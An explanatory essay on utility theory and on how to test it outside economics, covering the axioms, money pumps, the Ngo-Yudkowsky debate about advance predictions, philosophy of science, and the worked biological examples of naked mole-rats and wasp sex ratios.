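# Testing theories of utility and agency outside the domains they came from

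## What utility theory says and where it came from

Utility theory is a mathematical account of choice. It assigns a number to each possible outcome and treats the chooser as taking the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when the outcome is uncertain. Mathematicians and economists built the theory around gambling, insurance and shopping. Researchers have since applied it to worms, bacteria, whole markets and computer programs, where it is much less clear how to test it.

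Philosophers mostly treat utility theory as a rule for how people should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that economists often use it to describe how people do choose, or to predict their choices regardless of how they think. As a description, it fails in many real-life situations, even for humans. Still, the descriptive use is the one that matters outside human affairs, because things like bacteria can't follow advice about how to choose.

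### Preferences, utilities and gambles

A preference is a chooser's ranking of two options, either one above the other or both as equal. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. If someone likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 300, 2 and 1. When nothing is uncertain, only the order of the numbers matters.

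Under uncertainty the theory uses expected utility: the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, added up. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the chooser takes action a, and u(o) is the utility of that outcome.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used this idea in 1738 to explain why two sensible people can disagree about the same lottery ticket. The ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. It pays 10,000 on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would always buy it. Bernoulli thought that a rich man should buy it and a poor man should not, because an extra ducat adds less utility the more ducats one already has. The square root of wealth is a convenient measure of utility with this property.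 A man whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats has a utility of about 94.9 if he keeps it. If he buys the ticket, his utility is equally likely to be 141.4 or zero, an average of 70.7, so he should keep his money. A man with a million ducats has a utility of 1,000 if he declines. If he buys, he ends up with either 1,011,000 or 991,000 ducats, which gives an average utility of just under 1,000.5, so he should buy the ticket.

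The same curve explains why people buy insurance. Suppose a household has 10,000 ducats and a one-in-ten chance of losing 7,500. The average loss is 750. Without insurance, the household's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, which is the utility of having 9,025 ducats for certain. Full cover is therefore worth buying at any premium below 975, and an insurer who charges 850 makes a profit on average while leaving the customer better off.

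Comparing gambles requires more than the order of the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker's utilities are 10 for staying dry with free hands, 5 for staying dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities were 8, 4 and 2, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, but not on the unit or the zero point. If the original utilities are multiplied by 3 and increased by 7, taking the umbrella still has the higher expected utility, 22 to 19. Similarly, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and zero point of the scale without changing the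 weather.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Bernoulli left open where the utility numbers come from. The utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness, which economists could not easily measure. Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility* that in the 1930s and 1940s economists rebuilt their analysis on preferences alone and seemed to have eliminated utility for good. Almost at once, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought numerical utility back in their 1944 book on the theory of games. Their hypothesis was formally identical to Bernoulli's. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their main contribution was to derive it from axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

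*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the four axioms precisely enough for a computer program to check the whole proof. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, also ranks p at least as high as r.

Under continuity, if p is better than q and q is better than r, then some mixture of p and r with a high enough probability of p is better than q, and some mixture with a high enough probability of r is worse than q. A person who prefers a hundred dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death, must therefore accept some tiny risk of death to get the hundred dollars instead of the one. Under independence, a chooser who prefers p to q must also prefer a coin flip between p and r to a coin flip between q and r, whatever r is. Li describes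 independence as often the most controversial of the four axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles that differ only in a component shared by both gambles in each pair. Many people reverse their preference from one pair to the other, which violates independence.

The theorem is that if a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the chooser prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

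A game show with three prizes illustrates the construction. Suppose a contestant ranks a car above a holiday and the holiday above a cash prize, and we assign the car a utility of 1 and the cash a utility of 0. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that some gamble between the car and the cash is exactly as good to her as getting the holiday for sure. If that gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the car, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. Suppose she is then offered a coin flip between the holiday and the cash. By independence, she is indifferent to replacing the holiday with its equivalent gamble, which turns the coin flip into a 35 per cent chance of the car, with the cash otherwise. She must therefore prefer the coin flip to a 30 per cent chance of the car with the cash otherwise. This prediction about a choice she has not yet made follows from one measured indifference,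 and her actual choice could prove it wrong.

The 1 and the 0 at the start were arbitrary, and her preferences determined the other utilities. This is why the theorem fixes the utility function except for its scale and zero point.

The theorem is also conditional, and does not show that any person or organism satisfies the axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have cautioned that a chooser whom a utility function can represent need not *have* a utility function in any deeper sense. The same preferences can also be described as those of a chooser who holds incoherent degrees of belief and fails to maximise expected utility. Even if a utility function fits the preferences perfectly, this does not show that anything inside the chooser corresponds to the numbers.

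### Money pumps

The usual reason for thinking that preferences ought to satisfy the axioms is that violating them costs money. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves the chooser with the same goods but less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a collector, Ann, prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and has $100. A dealer offers her C for A, and she accepts. He then offers her B for C, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers her A for B plus one dollar. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays. She now owns A again but has only $99, and after a hundred such rounds she would own A and have no money.

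No utility function could have produced Ann's choices, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. A set of choices is coherent if a single utility function (with probabilities, where there is risk) could have produced them all, so Ann's choices are not coherent.

The pump assumes that Ann considers each offer on its own, that a small fee doesn't change her preferences, and that she learns nothing from losing. As *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* points out, losing to somebody better informed is not a sign of irrationality, so a fair test has to let Ann know the sequence of offers in advance. But then she can escape by reasoning backwards. If she ever holds B, she will pay the dollar for A, so at the second offer she is really choosing between keeping C and ending up with A minus a dollar. She prefers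 C, so she accepts the first trade and refuses the second. If the dealer then leaves, she has paid nothing and her preferences are still circular. The paper responds, as its title indicates, with a different pump meant to catch a chooser who does look ahead. Ann could also escape by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which Gustafsson's book lists among the influential objections to such arguments.

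Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and almost one for continuity. The argument for completeness is the weak point. Suppose Ann cannot rank A against B, or A minus a dollar against B. She might swap A for B, then B for A minus a dollar, and end up worse off. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in 2023, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that a formal choice rule by Petersen protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps in general. Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for the other axioms, so this objection weakens those arguments too.

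A commenter on the online essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* denies that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is about coherence at all. The commenter argues that only two of the four axioms concern exploitation, and that those two do not mention probability, so the "expected" in expected utility needs support from other theorems. Gustafsson's argument for independence counts against this view, but it also relies on completeness. Money pumps show that circular preferences are risky for a chooser who meets a dealer and does not think ahead, but they do not show that everything that survives must have a utility function.

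### Shops, casinos and everything else

Utility theory also came from the study of shopping. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their purchases, an approach called revealed preference. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) give the example of a shopper who has $8 to spend on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If she buys four apples and two oranges when she could have bought two apples and three oranges for the same price, she reveals that she likes the first basket at least as much as the second. After observing her choices under enough different prices and budgets, economists can check whether they are consistent using an exact test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). When no risk is involved, only the order of the utilities matters.

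In a shop or a casino, the elements that utility theory needs are already defined. Goods have marked prices, the rules of the game fix the odds, and the customer is clearly choosing something. Elsewhere the investigator has to supply these elements. In the experiments by Katzen and colleagues, the chooser is a worm with 302 neurons, and the goods are two species of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow faster than the other. The relative abundance of the two foods serves as their prices, and electrical recordings of feeding serve as the record of purchases. Applying utility theory outside the domains it came from means making a translation of this kind and then claiming that the translated system satisfies the axioms, at least roughly. Whether the translation is fair depends on facts about worms, which theorems about lotteries cannot establish.

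A system can have a utility function without making plans. In the AI debate that prompted much of the recent interest in these questions, "consequentialism" means selecting actions by their predicted outcomes, not the ethical doctrine of the same name. During a 2021 dispute between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky about what utility theory predicts, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that consequentialism and expected utility can each occur without the other. For example, some force fields in physics have a potential at every position, so a round trip never yields a net gain. Coherent preferences have the same mathematical structure, but a force field does not predict outcomes or select actions.

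Conversely, a system with enough resources can pursue an outcome wastefully. A millionaire who wants a house by summer may hire two crews for the same job and sell timber that he buys back at a loss a week later. He chooses his actions by their results and gets his house, but his spending is incoherent. Wentworth still expects consequentialism to usually produce roughly coherent behaviour. He also conceded that he knew of no good mathematical formulation of the concept as he understood Yudkowsky to use it, which makes it hard to tell whether two people arguing about it mean the same thing.

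The word "rational" causes similar trouble. The biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses of it in 2006, and Katzen and colleagues restate them. A decision is psychologically rational if the chooser reached it by reasoning logically. Choices are rational in the economist's sense, which Katzen and colleagues call technical rationality, if they are consistent with one another, however the chooser arrived at them. Behaviour is biologically rational if it serves inclusive fitness, meaning the success of an organism's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

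None of these requires any of the others. A worm can choose consistently without reasoning, and a person can reason carefully and choose consistently but decide to have no children. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) report in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* that Kacelnik and two colleagues also showed that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. An animal that always prefers poisonous berries to wholesome ones is consistent but will soon die. An animal with circular preferences among three foods loses nothing if it never meets more than two of them. So evolution gives some reason to look for consistent choice in living things, but does not guarantee it.

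The claim that a bacterium or a market maximises utility is therefore a claim about consistency. It does not require the system to reason, plan or leave many descendants, which makes it easier to believe. But the investigator decides what counts as an option, an outcome and a preference, often after seeing what the system did, and can usually adjust those decisions until some set of numbers fits. This makes it hard to tell whether the theory holds in a new domain.

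## Must a deep theory make surprising predictions?

One way to test a theory in a new domain is to use it to predict something nobody knows yet, then check the prediction. On 14 September 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky whether utility theory had ever passed such a test. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that this didn't happen much and that he didn't see this as a reason to doubt the theory.

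Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about advanced AI in a text chat. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable AI to choose its actions by their predicted outcomes (consequentialism), which is a large part of why he expects it to be dangerous. Ngo agreed that a lot of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he thought that real systems are messy and that this usually makes such abstractions less applicable. So how confident Yudkowsky could be depended on how good the evidence for his abstraction was.

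### The argument step by step

Ngo began by asking what a human's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky said the concept was hard to convey without exercises, in which a student might take an agent whose choices supposedly cannot obey expected utility, work out how to pump money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times. Ngo then proposed an agent whose sense of honour leads it to turn money down. Yudkowsky replied that either an observer can see how honour helps the agent reach some outcome, or honour is not something that selection for other outcomes would have produced.

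Ngo objected that people often don't experience their principles as means to anything. The instinct not to kill is one example, though evolution produced it. Yudkowsky replied that people understand their own motives poorly, and that those motives still have a consequentialist structure. He sees expected utility in anything that weights possible futures differently when it plans, even if it never thinks about numbers. He may be right about such principles, but his answer is hard to check for anyone who doesn't already interpret behaviour as he does.

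Ngo asked for evidence that others could check. He argued that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected areas, so if expected utility is a deep theory, as Yudkowsky holds, it should have produced some successful advance predictions, meaning ones that somebody derived from it before anyone knew the result. He considered a lack of such predictions a warning sign, but said he was uncertain whether the theory was shallow.

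Yudkowsky mainly replied that a theory can be deep without surprising anyone, because its deep predictions are "covered by shallow predictions that people made earlier". His example was evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic, Simplicio, objects that he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. When the evolutionary psychologist explains that she meant orgasms, Simplicio says he already knew about those, so they can't count as a prediction. Yudkowsky thinks Simplicio has overlooked the strongest evidence there is, because if evolution had not shaped human psychology, organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

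He also pointed out that natural selection shaped human brains for life on the savanna, yet humans went to the moon, and he called this much deeper evidence for utility than anything in economics. In another of his examples, a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, and the theory predicts that they will look for a way around it. More generally, the theory predicts that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and favour actions that probably lead to what they want most.

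Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory, but he thought such evidence was easy to come by because any theory can fit the past. Yudkowsky called this false. He said a theory fits the past only if somebody validly derives the past from it, and people who make bad theories fit derive it invalidly. Ngo answered that they were arguing about whether Yudkowsky's own derivations were valid. People have often badly overestimated how much the existing data favoured a theory because it matched the data beautifully. Ngo thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. He added that many people have misapplied evolutionary psychology too, and that it's very hard to tell who has done so without asking them for advance predictions.

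They also disagreed about what to do when data are scarce. Yudkowsky said that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that scientists have already observed what both did. He argued that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought the scarcity made things worse, because a theory of intelligent agency should have predicted something new about at least one of the two.

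Ngo's first premise, that deep theories tend to have unexpected applications, is hard to deny as a generalisation. But how much the absence of such applications counts against utility theory depends on how hard people have looked for them, which neither man discussed. The absence would be strong evidence against the theory if hundreds of biologists had tried and failed to derive new facts from it, but it would mean little if almost nobody outside economics had tried.

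In another transcript from the same series, Yudkowsky does give credit for advance predictions. He and Ngo discuss GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and he counts its abilities as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction" about them. In the September conversation, Yudkowsky also said that he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed advance predictions, and that he would then speak as flatly as he does about perpetual motion machines. Without such a theory, he compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, less confidently than he would with a map. So he agrees that advance predictions should raise confidence, but he doesn't think their absence should stop him from drawing conclusions.

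### Do successful uses of the mathematics count?

Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories as well. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to very successful new predictions. Asked for an example from probability, he named most applications of the central limit theorem.

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent random quantities approximately follows a bell curve under mild conditions, even if the individual quantities do not. A single roll of a fair die does not follow a bell curve, because each number from 1 to 6 is equally likely. But the average of a hundred rolls will fall between about 3.17 and 3.83 roughly 95 per cent of the time. Someone who had never rolled a die a hundred times could correctly predict this from the theorem.

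Yudkowsky answered that, by this standard, he could claim every optimisation algorithm that uses expected utility. He mentioned optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to quit searching. In its best-known problem, an employer wants to hire the best applicant but interviews them in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. With a long list, the employer should reject roughly the first 37 per cent and then hire the next applicant who beats all of them. This finds the best applicant about 37 per cent of the time, and few people would guess either number. But Yudkowsky thought counting such results was too easy and invalid, and not very relevant to whether the same structure appears inside an advanced AI. Ngo called them better than nothing, but thought they reflected shallower properties of the theory.

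A commenter later suggested a stronger candidate, the Bellman equation, on which much of reinforcement learning rests. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. In its simplest form the equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there, and the sum is the average value of the situations s′ that may follow. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its charger and loses 1 for each step. The position one step from the charger is worth 9 points, and the position two steps away is worth 8. If the program has stored 3 for the second position, that value is inconsistent with the neighbouring position's, and the program corrects it. The commenter pointed out that a program can start with random values, adjust them until they agree with one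 another, and end up behaving optimally. The AI company DeepMind built on this method to train programs that played Atari video games. Ngo found the example helpful but said he would need to think much more about how far it supported Yudkowsky's uses of the theory.

The success of these programs supports theories of utility and agency less than dice support probability theory. A hundred rolls test whether dice meet the conditions of the central limit theorem, because nobody designed dice to obey it. These programs, however, were designed around expected reward. Their success shows that expected utility is a good basis for design, and it might lead one to expect that other successful systems have come to resemble that design, but it can't show that a system nobody built this way has done so.

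### Metaphors and the burden of proof

In the comments under the transcript, Ngo explained more carefully why he wanted predictions. He regards expected utility as well defined "in very limited artificial domains". Outside them, he doubted that it was a theory in any meaningful sense and thought it might be only a set of intuitions about how to stretch a formalism. He compared it, with some exaggeration, to using fluid dynamics to explain the economy. People can describe money as flowing and markets as turbulent, but nobody has derived anything about prices from the equations for water. His more realistic example was cultural evolution. Ngo thinks it's a real and important phenomenon, but that calling it evolution is closer to an evocative metaphor than to a truth that will hold in very new circumstances. He wanted advance predictions because they help separate precise abstractions from such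 metaphors, much as asking people to bet helps separate what they predicted from what they made up afterwards.

Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was holding a mathematical idea to the standard of an empirical theory like Newton's. Another commenter, dxu, thought that a critic who expects utility theory to fail should first say where and how, which Ngo had not done. Without that, dxu was not much moved by complaints that the theory had made too few advance predictions. dxu also asked for an example of a deep theory with unexpected applications, and for an explanation of why a lack of such applications would have shown that something was wrong with the theory.

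Ngo admitted that he had no model of how the theory would fail. He thought most attempts to unify very different phenomena are too vague to be wrong, so a critic has nothing to refute. If dxu's rule held generally, anyone could claim to have a deep theory linking advanced AI to capitalism, or to symbolic logic, and expect to be believed until a critic found the flaw.

dxu's demand is reasonable once the proponent has stated what the theory forbids. A chemist who doubts a published reaction can say which step she expects to fail, because the paper lists the steps. Before that point the first move belongs to the proponent. Ngo did not need a rival theory of intelligence in order to ask for a definite claim, though he would need one, or at least a rough one, to judge how surprising the claim was.

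### What philosophers say about prediction

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and the chat's moderator, suspected that the two men disagreed about which conclusions can be drawn from which kinds of observation. Philosophers of science have long argued about this, usually under the heading of prediction and accommodation. A theorist accommodates a fact by fitting a theory to it when the fact is already known.

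Karl Popper gave the best-known argument on Ngo's side. He held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the prediction was risky. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to measure how much gravity bends light. Einstein's theory implied a bend about twice as large as a calculation from Newton's, so the photographs could have refuted it. For a time, Popper thought that evolutionary theory made no comparably risky predictions. Braude (1997) points out in *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality* that opponents of evolution kept citing this view after Popper withdrew it in 1978. Popper's mistake should make anyone careful about calling a broad theory untestable because its familiar predictions look too easy.

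Imre Lakatos applied a similar standard to whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Scientists adjust their theories when something goes wrong. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these succeed, and degenerating if they only explain facts that others have already found. On this view, Yudkowsky may explain honour as a disguised means to some end, provided that the explanation eventually leads to a new prediction about when people act honourably.

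John Worrall, a student of Lakatos, argued that whether a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used it to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. Suppose a physicist calculates the wavelength of a lamp's light from the spacing of the bright bands it makes after passing through two slits. That spacing can't count as a success for the wavelength she calculated from it, but the spacing from a different pair of slits can, even if somebody wrote it down fifty years earlier. Philosophers call a fact of this second kind use-novel. Worrall also studied how a committee of the French Academy judged Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light in 1819. One member, Siméon Poisson, had derived the seemingly absurd consequence that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a disc's shadow, and François Arago looked and found the spot. According to Worrall, the committee gave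 this prediction no more weight than Fresnel's account of patterns it already knew about.

This helps Yudkowsky with one of his examples. Nobody adjusted the theory of natural selection to fit the fact that sex is pleasurable, because the theory directly implies that animals will tend to like what leads to offspring. The moon landing is a harder case, because nobody wrote down the astronauts' or the government's utility function beforehand. We learn that they valued reaching the moon, or beating the Soviet Union there, largely from the fact that they spent so much on it, and to that extent we are inferring the utilities from the expedition they are supposed to explain.

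Deborah Mayo uses a different standard, on which a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have produced a result that fit it less well had it been false. This does not always require new data or a claim made in advance. A teacher who averages her students' marks builds her claim about the class average entirely from the data, but she still tests it severely, because the arithmetic would almost certainly have given a different answer if the average had been different. But "people want some things more than others" does badly by this standard. Almost any account of human beings agrees with it, including accounts on which their choices are thoroughly incoherent, so checking it would not have exposed the error if utility theory were false.

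A later reviewer of the transcript sided with Yudkowsky for a different reason, arguing that most correct theories make no amazing predictions but unify predictions people had already made for shallower reasons. Newton's theory of gravity did unify falling bodies, the tides and the orbits of the planets, most of which astronomers and sailors had described before him. But that unification was impressive because the same law, with the same constants, had to account for all of them. If utilities are chosen afresh for each application of utility theory, the applications have much less in common than Newton's did.

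An outsider can also use advance predictions to judge the person who makes them. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people, each with a list of a hundred coin tosses. One watched the first 99 tosses, copied them down, and added a guess about the last. The other wrote the same list before the first toss and has been right 99 times. Both predict heads on the last toss, but anyone would trust the second person more, because she evidently has some way of telling how the coin will land. Ngo made much the same point to a commenter who thought that people with good intuitions should trust them. He was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what others should believe if they lack the time to acquire and check those intuitions themselves.

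### A calculation with odds

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference surprise makes. In terms of odds it is

new odds = old odds × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if the theory is false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that utility theory describes some new kind of system, which is odds of 1:4. She then learns that an obvious prediction has come true, one that had a probability of 0.99 if the theory is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. Her new odds are 0.25 × 0.99/0.95, or about 0.26:1, which is a probability of just under 21 per cent.

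Suppose instead that the prediction was surprising, with a probability of 0.8 if the theory is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. The new odds are 0.25 × 0.8/0.02, which is 10:1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. The theory gave this result a lower probability than the obvious one, but the result was very unlikely if the theory was wrong. She would need about ninety independent obvious successes to reach the same odds. Observing that people want money, then houses, then holidays would not count as three independent successes.

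If the obvious prediction fails, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.01/0.05, or 0.05:1. If the surprising one fails, they fall to 0.25 × 0.2/0.98, which is almost the same. The failure of an obvious prediction therefore counts heavily against a theory, even though its success would have added little support.

This calculation depends on the second probability, the chance of the result if the theory is false, which has no meaning until someone says what else might be true. Here dxu had a point, because Ngo could not show that the moon landing was weak evidence without some idea of what humans would be like if utility theory did not describe them, and he never quite supplied one.

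### When an old fact can still decide something

Bayes's rule does not depend on when a fact was discovered, so a fact known for centuries can still favour one theory over another. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a technical difficulty in 1980. If we are already certain of a fact, its probability is 1 whichever theory is true, and the rule leaves the odds unchanged. The usual remedy is to ask how probable each theory would have made the fact for someone who didn't know it. Yudkowsky was doing this when he asked what organisms would want if evolution had not shaped their psychology.

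A theory can gain strong support by explaining a fact that was already known. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers later put the excess at about 43 seconds of arc per century. Some proposed an undiscovered planet and others a small change to the law of gravity, but neither worked. In November 1915 Einstein derived the figure from his new theory of gravity. The fact was more than fifty years old, but it counted heavily in his favor because Newton's theory had failed to explain it and his own had no number he could adjust to fit it.

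By the same standard, sexual pleasure is good evidence against a theory that gives animals their desires at random, because few of the things they might enjoy have anything to do with offspring. It is much weaker evidence for one school of evolutionary psychology over another, since every school accepts it. As a way forward, Yudkowsky said that with much more work, one could predict how strongly animals want various things from how much each contributes to reproduction.

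The strength of the moon landing as evidence also depends on the view it is compared with. Apollo is excellent evidence against the view, which some people might have held, that brains shaped for hunting and gathering could only ever solve similar problems. It shows that humans can work towards an outcome no ancestor ever encountered, which is evidence of consequentialism. But it is poor evidence that their choices are coherent, since a space programme can reach its goal while spending incoherently, like the millionaire who hires two crews for one house. Ngo's doubts were mostly about how far the abstraction extends, and many of them remain despite the landing.

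The regulation example is even weaker as it stands, because people who have no consistent preferences and just copy whichever neighbour seems to be getting rich will also find their way round a rule eventually. Separating them from expected-utility maximisers would require a prediction that copying does not explain. Suppose breaking a rule earns a trader $1,000, inspectors catch one offender in ten, and the fine is $8,000. A trader who cares only about average income should break the rule, because he loses only $800 on average in fines. If the fine rises to $12,000, his average loss is $1,200 and he should stop at once, before any of his neighbours has paid the new fine. A trader who learns only by copying would carry on until he saw others suffer. Stopping when a fine rises is familiar behaviour, but the two theories predict that it will happen at different times.

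### The naked mole-rat

Evolutionary theory was Ngo's example of a deep theory that has produced new predictions as well as fitting old facts. Richard Alexander, a zoologist at the University of Michigan, made one of the most striking predictions, about eusocial animals, which live in colonies like those of ants. Gadagkar (2021), in *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*, gives the three standard criteria for eusociality: group members care for the young together, only some of them breed while others work, and generations overlap so that offspring help their parents. In the early 1970s, biologists knew of many eusocial insects but no eusocial vertebrates.

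William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that ants, bees and wasps became eusocial so often because of their unusual genetics. Males have one set of chromosomes and females have two, which makes full sisters more closely related to one another than a mother is to her daughters. A worker can therefore pass on more of her genes by raising sisters than by having young of her own. Alexander argued in 1974 that parental care, and the chance it gives parents to turn their young into helpers, was a more powerful factor. His critics answered that birds and mammals are devoted parents, so some of them ought to be eusocial too.

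Alexander could have replied that birds and mammals have far fewer species than insects and have existed for less time. Instead, as Braude tells it, he worked out what a eusocial vertebrate would be like if one had evolved. He started from primitive termites, which nest inside logs. The nest would have to be safe and expandable, with plenty of food nearby that the animals could collect at little risk. Few logs could hold a large colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live entirely underground. That suggested a mammal, specifically a rodent. It would eat big roots and tubers, because small, scattered food better suits animals that forage alone. Its main predator would be something like a snake, which could enter the burrow but could be stopped by one or a few brave defenders. Plants in tropical regions with wet and dry seasons tend to store water and nutrients in large tubers, and hard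 clay keeps out digging predators, so Alexander placed his animal in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

He described it in lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At the last lecture on Braude's list, in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a perfect description of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent from East Africa. Vaughan suggested he contact Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied the animal's ecology and physiology. Nobody then knew how its colonies worked. Jarvis reported in 1981 that they were eusocial, and later field and laboratory studies found the same.

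The twelve features in Alexander's description don't count as twelve separate successes, because several follow from others and zoologists already knew where naked mole-rats live and what they eat. The new fact was that they have a queen and workers. If ecology had nothing to do with eusociality, there was only a tiny chance that the one mammal matching his description would have this social system. The result also favoured Alexander's view over the view that the insects' unusual chromosomes were essential, since mole-rats don't have them.

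Braude compares the case to the discovery of Neptune in 1846, after two astronomers had calculated that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. But Alexander took less of a risk. He had said what a eusocial vertebrate would be like, and his theory could have survived if there were none. A theory can gain a lot of support from such a prediction even if failure would barely count against it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of finding such an animal was 0.1 if Alexander was right and 0.001 if he was wrong. Finding one would multiply the odds that he was right by 100, while failing to find one would reduce them by only about a tenth.

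The historical record is also thin. Braude, who has studied naked mole-rats, cites the lectures but no printed version of the model from before the discovery. According to Gadagkar, Alexander's lectures influenced Jarvis, so she may have known what she was hoping to see. A prediction of this kind also needs a definition that everyone accepts before the evidence comes in, and "eusocial" did not have one. Science News' *First mammal joins the eusocial club* reports that the biologist Bernard Crespi had doubted whether the animals qualified, because the castes of a eusocial species should differ permanently in body, as winged queen ants do from their wingless workers. After gathering data for ten years, an international team reported that breeding females have specialised vertebrae that make them longer than the rest of the colony, and Crespi then accepted that this looked like eusociality.

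### Hamilton's sex ratio

Hamilton himself produced an example that is easier to check. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most species have about as many sons as daughters. If males are scarce, each of them fathers more young on average, so parents who have sons leave more grandchildren. This advantage lasts until males are no longer scarce. In 1967 Hamilton noticed that the argument assumes that males compete for mates across a whole population. In some tiny wasps, the young mate where they hatch, and only the females then fly away. If only one mother has laid eggs in a place, her sons compete only with each other, and most of them add nothing to her number of grandchildren.

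Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in the same patch. A mother gains one unit for each daughter, and one unit for each female that her sons mate with. If a fraction s of her young are sons while every other mother produces a fraction t, her success is proportional to

W = (1 − s) + s · [(1 − s) + (n − 1)(1 − t)] / [s + (n − 1)t]

The fraction after the second s is the number of females in the patch divided by the number of males, which is the average number of mates per son. At a stable ratio, no mother can do better by changing her own s while the others keep theirs. Setting the derivative of W with respect to s to zero, and then setting s equal to t, gives

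s = (n − 1)/2n

With two mothers, a quarter of the offspring should therefore be sons, with three mothers a third, and with ten mothers 45 per cent. As the number of mothers grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's half. For a single mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

An example with two mothers who have 20 eggs each shows why the ratio is stable. If both have 5 sons and 15 daughters, there are 30 females and 10 males, so each son gets three mates on average. Each mother scores 15 + 5 × 3 = 30. If one of them switches to 10 sons and 10 daughters, there are 25 females and 15 males, and her score drops to about 26.7. If she instead has 2 sons and 18 daughters, it drops to about 27.4.

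Hamilton already knew of insects and mites that mate in this way and have far more daughters than sons, so that part of his paper explained known facts. His formula went further by relating the sex ratio to the number of mothers. In the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae, only about one in ten of a lone female's offspring are sons. The proportion rises towards a half as more females share the hosts.

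John Werren tested a stranger consequence in 1980. Suppose one wasp has already left 27 daughters and 3 sons in a pupa, and a second wasp adds a single egg. A daughter would produce one female's worth of offspring, but a son, competing with three other males for the 27 females, would father the offspring of almost seven on average. A second wasp that lays only a few eggs should therefore lay mostly sons, although the same wasp would have laid mostly daughters in a fresh pupa. Werren found that second wasps did shift toward sons, and that the shift was larger when their broods were small compared with the first wasp's.

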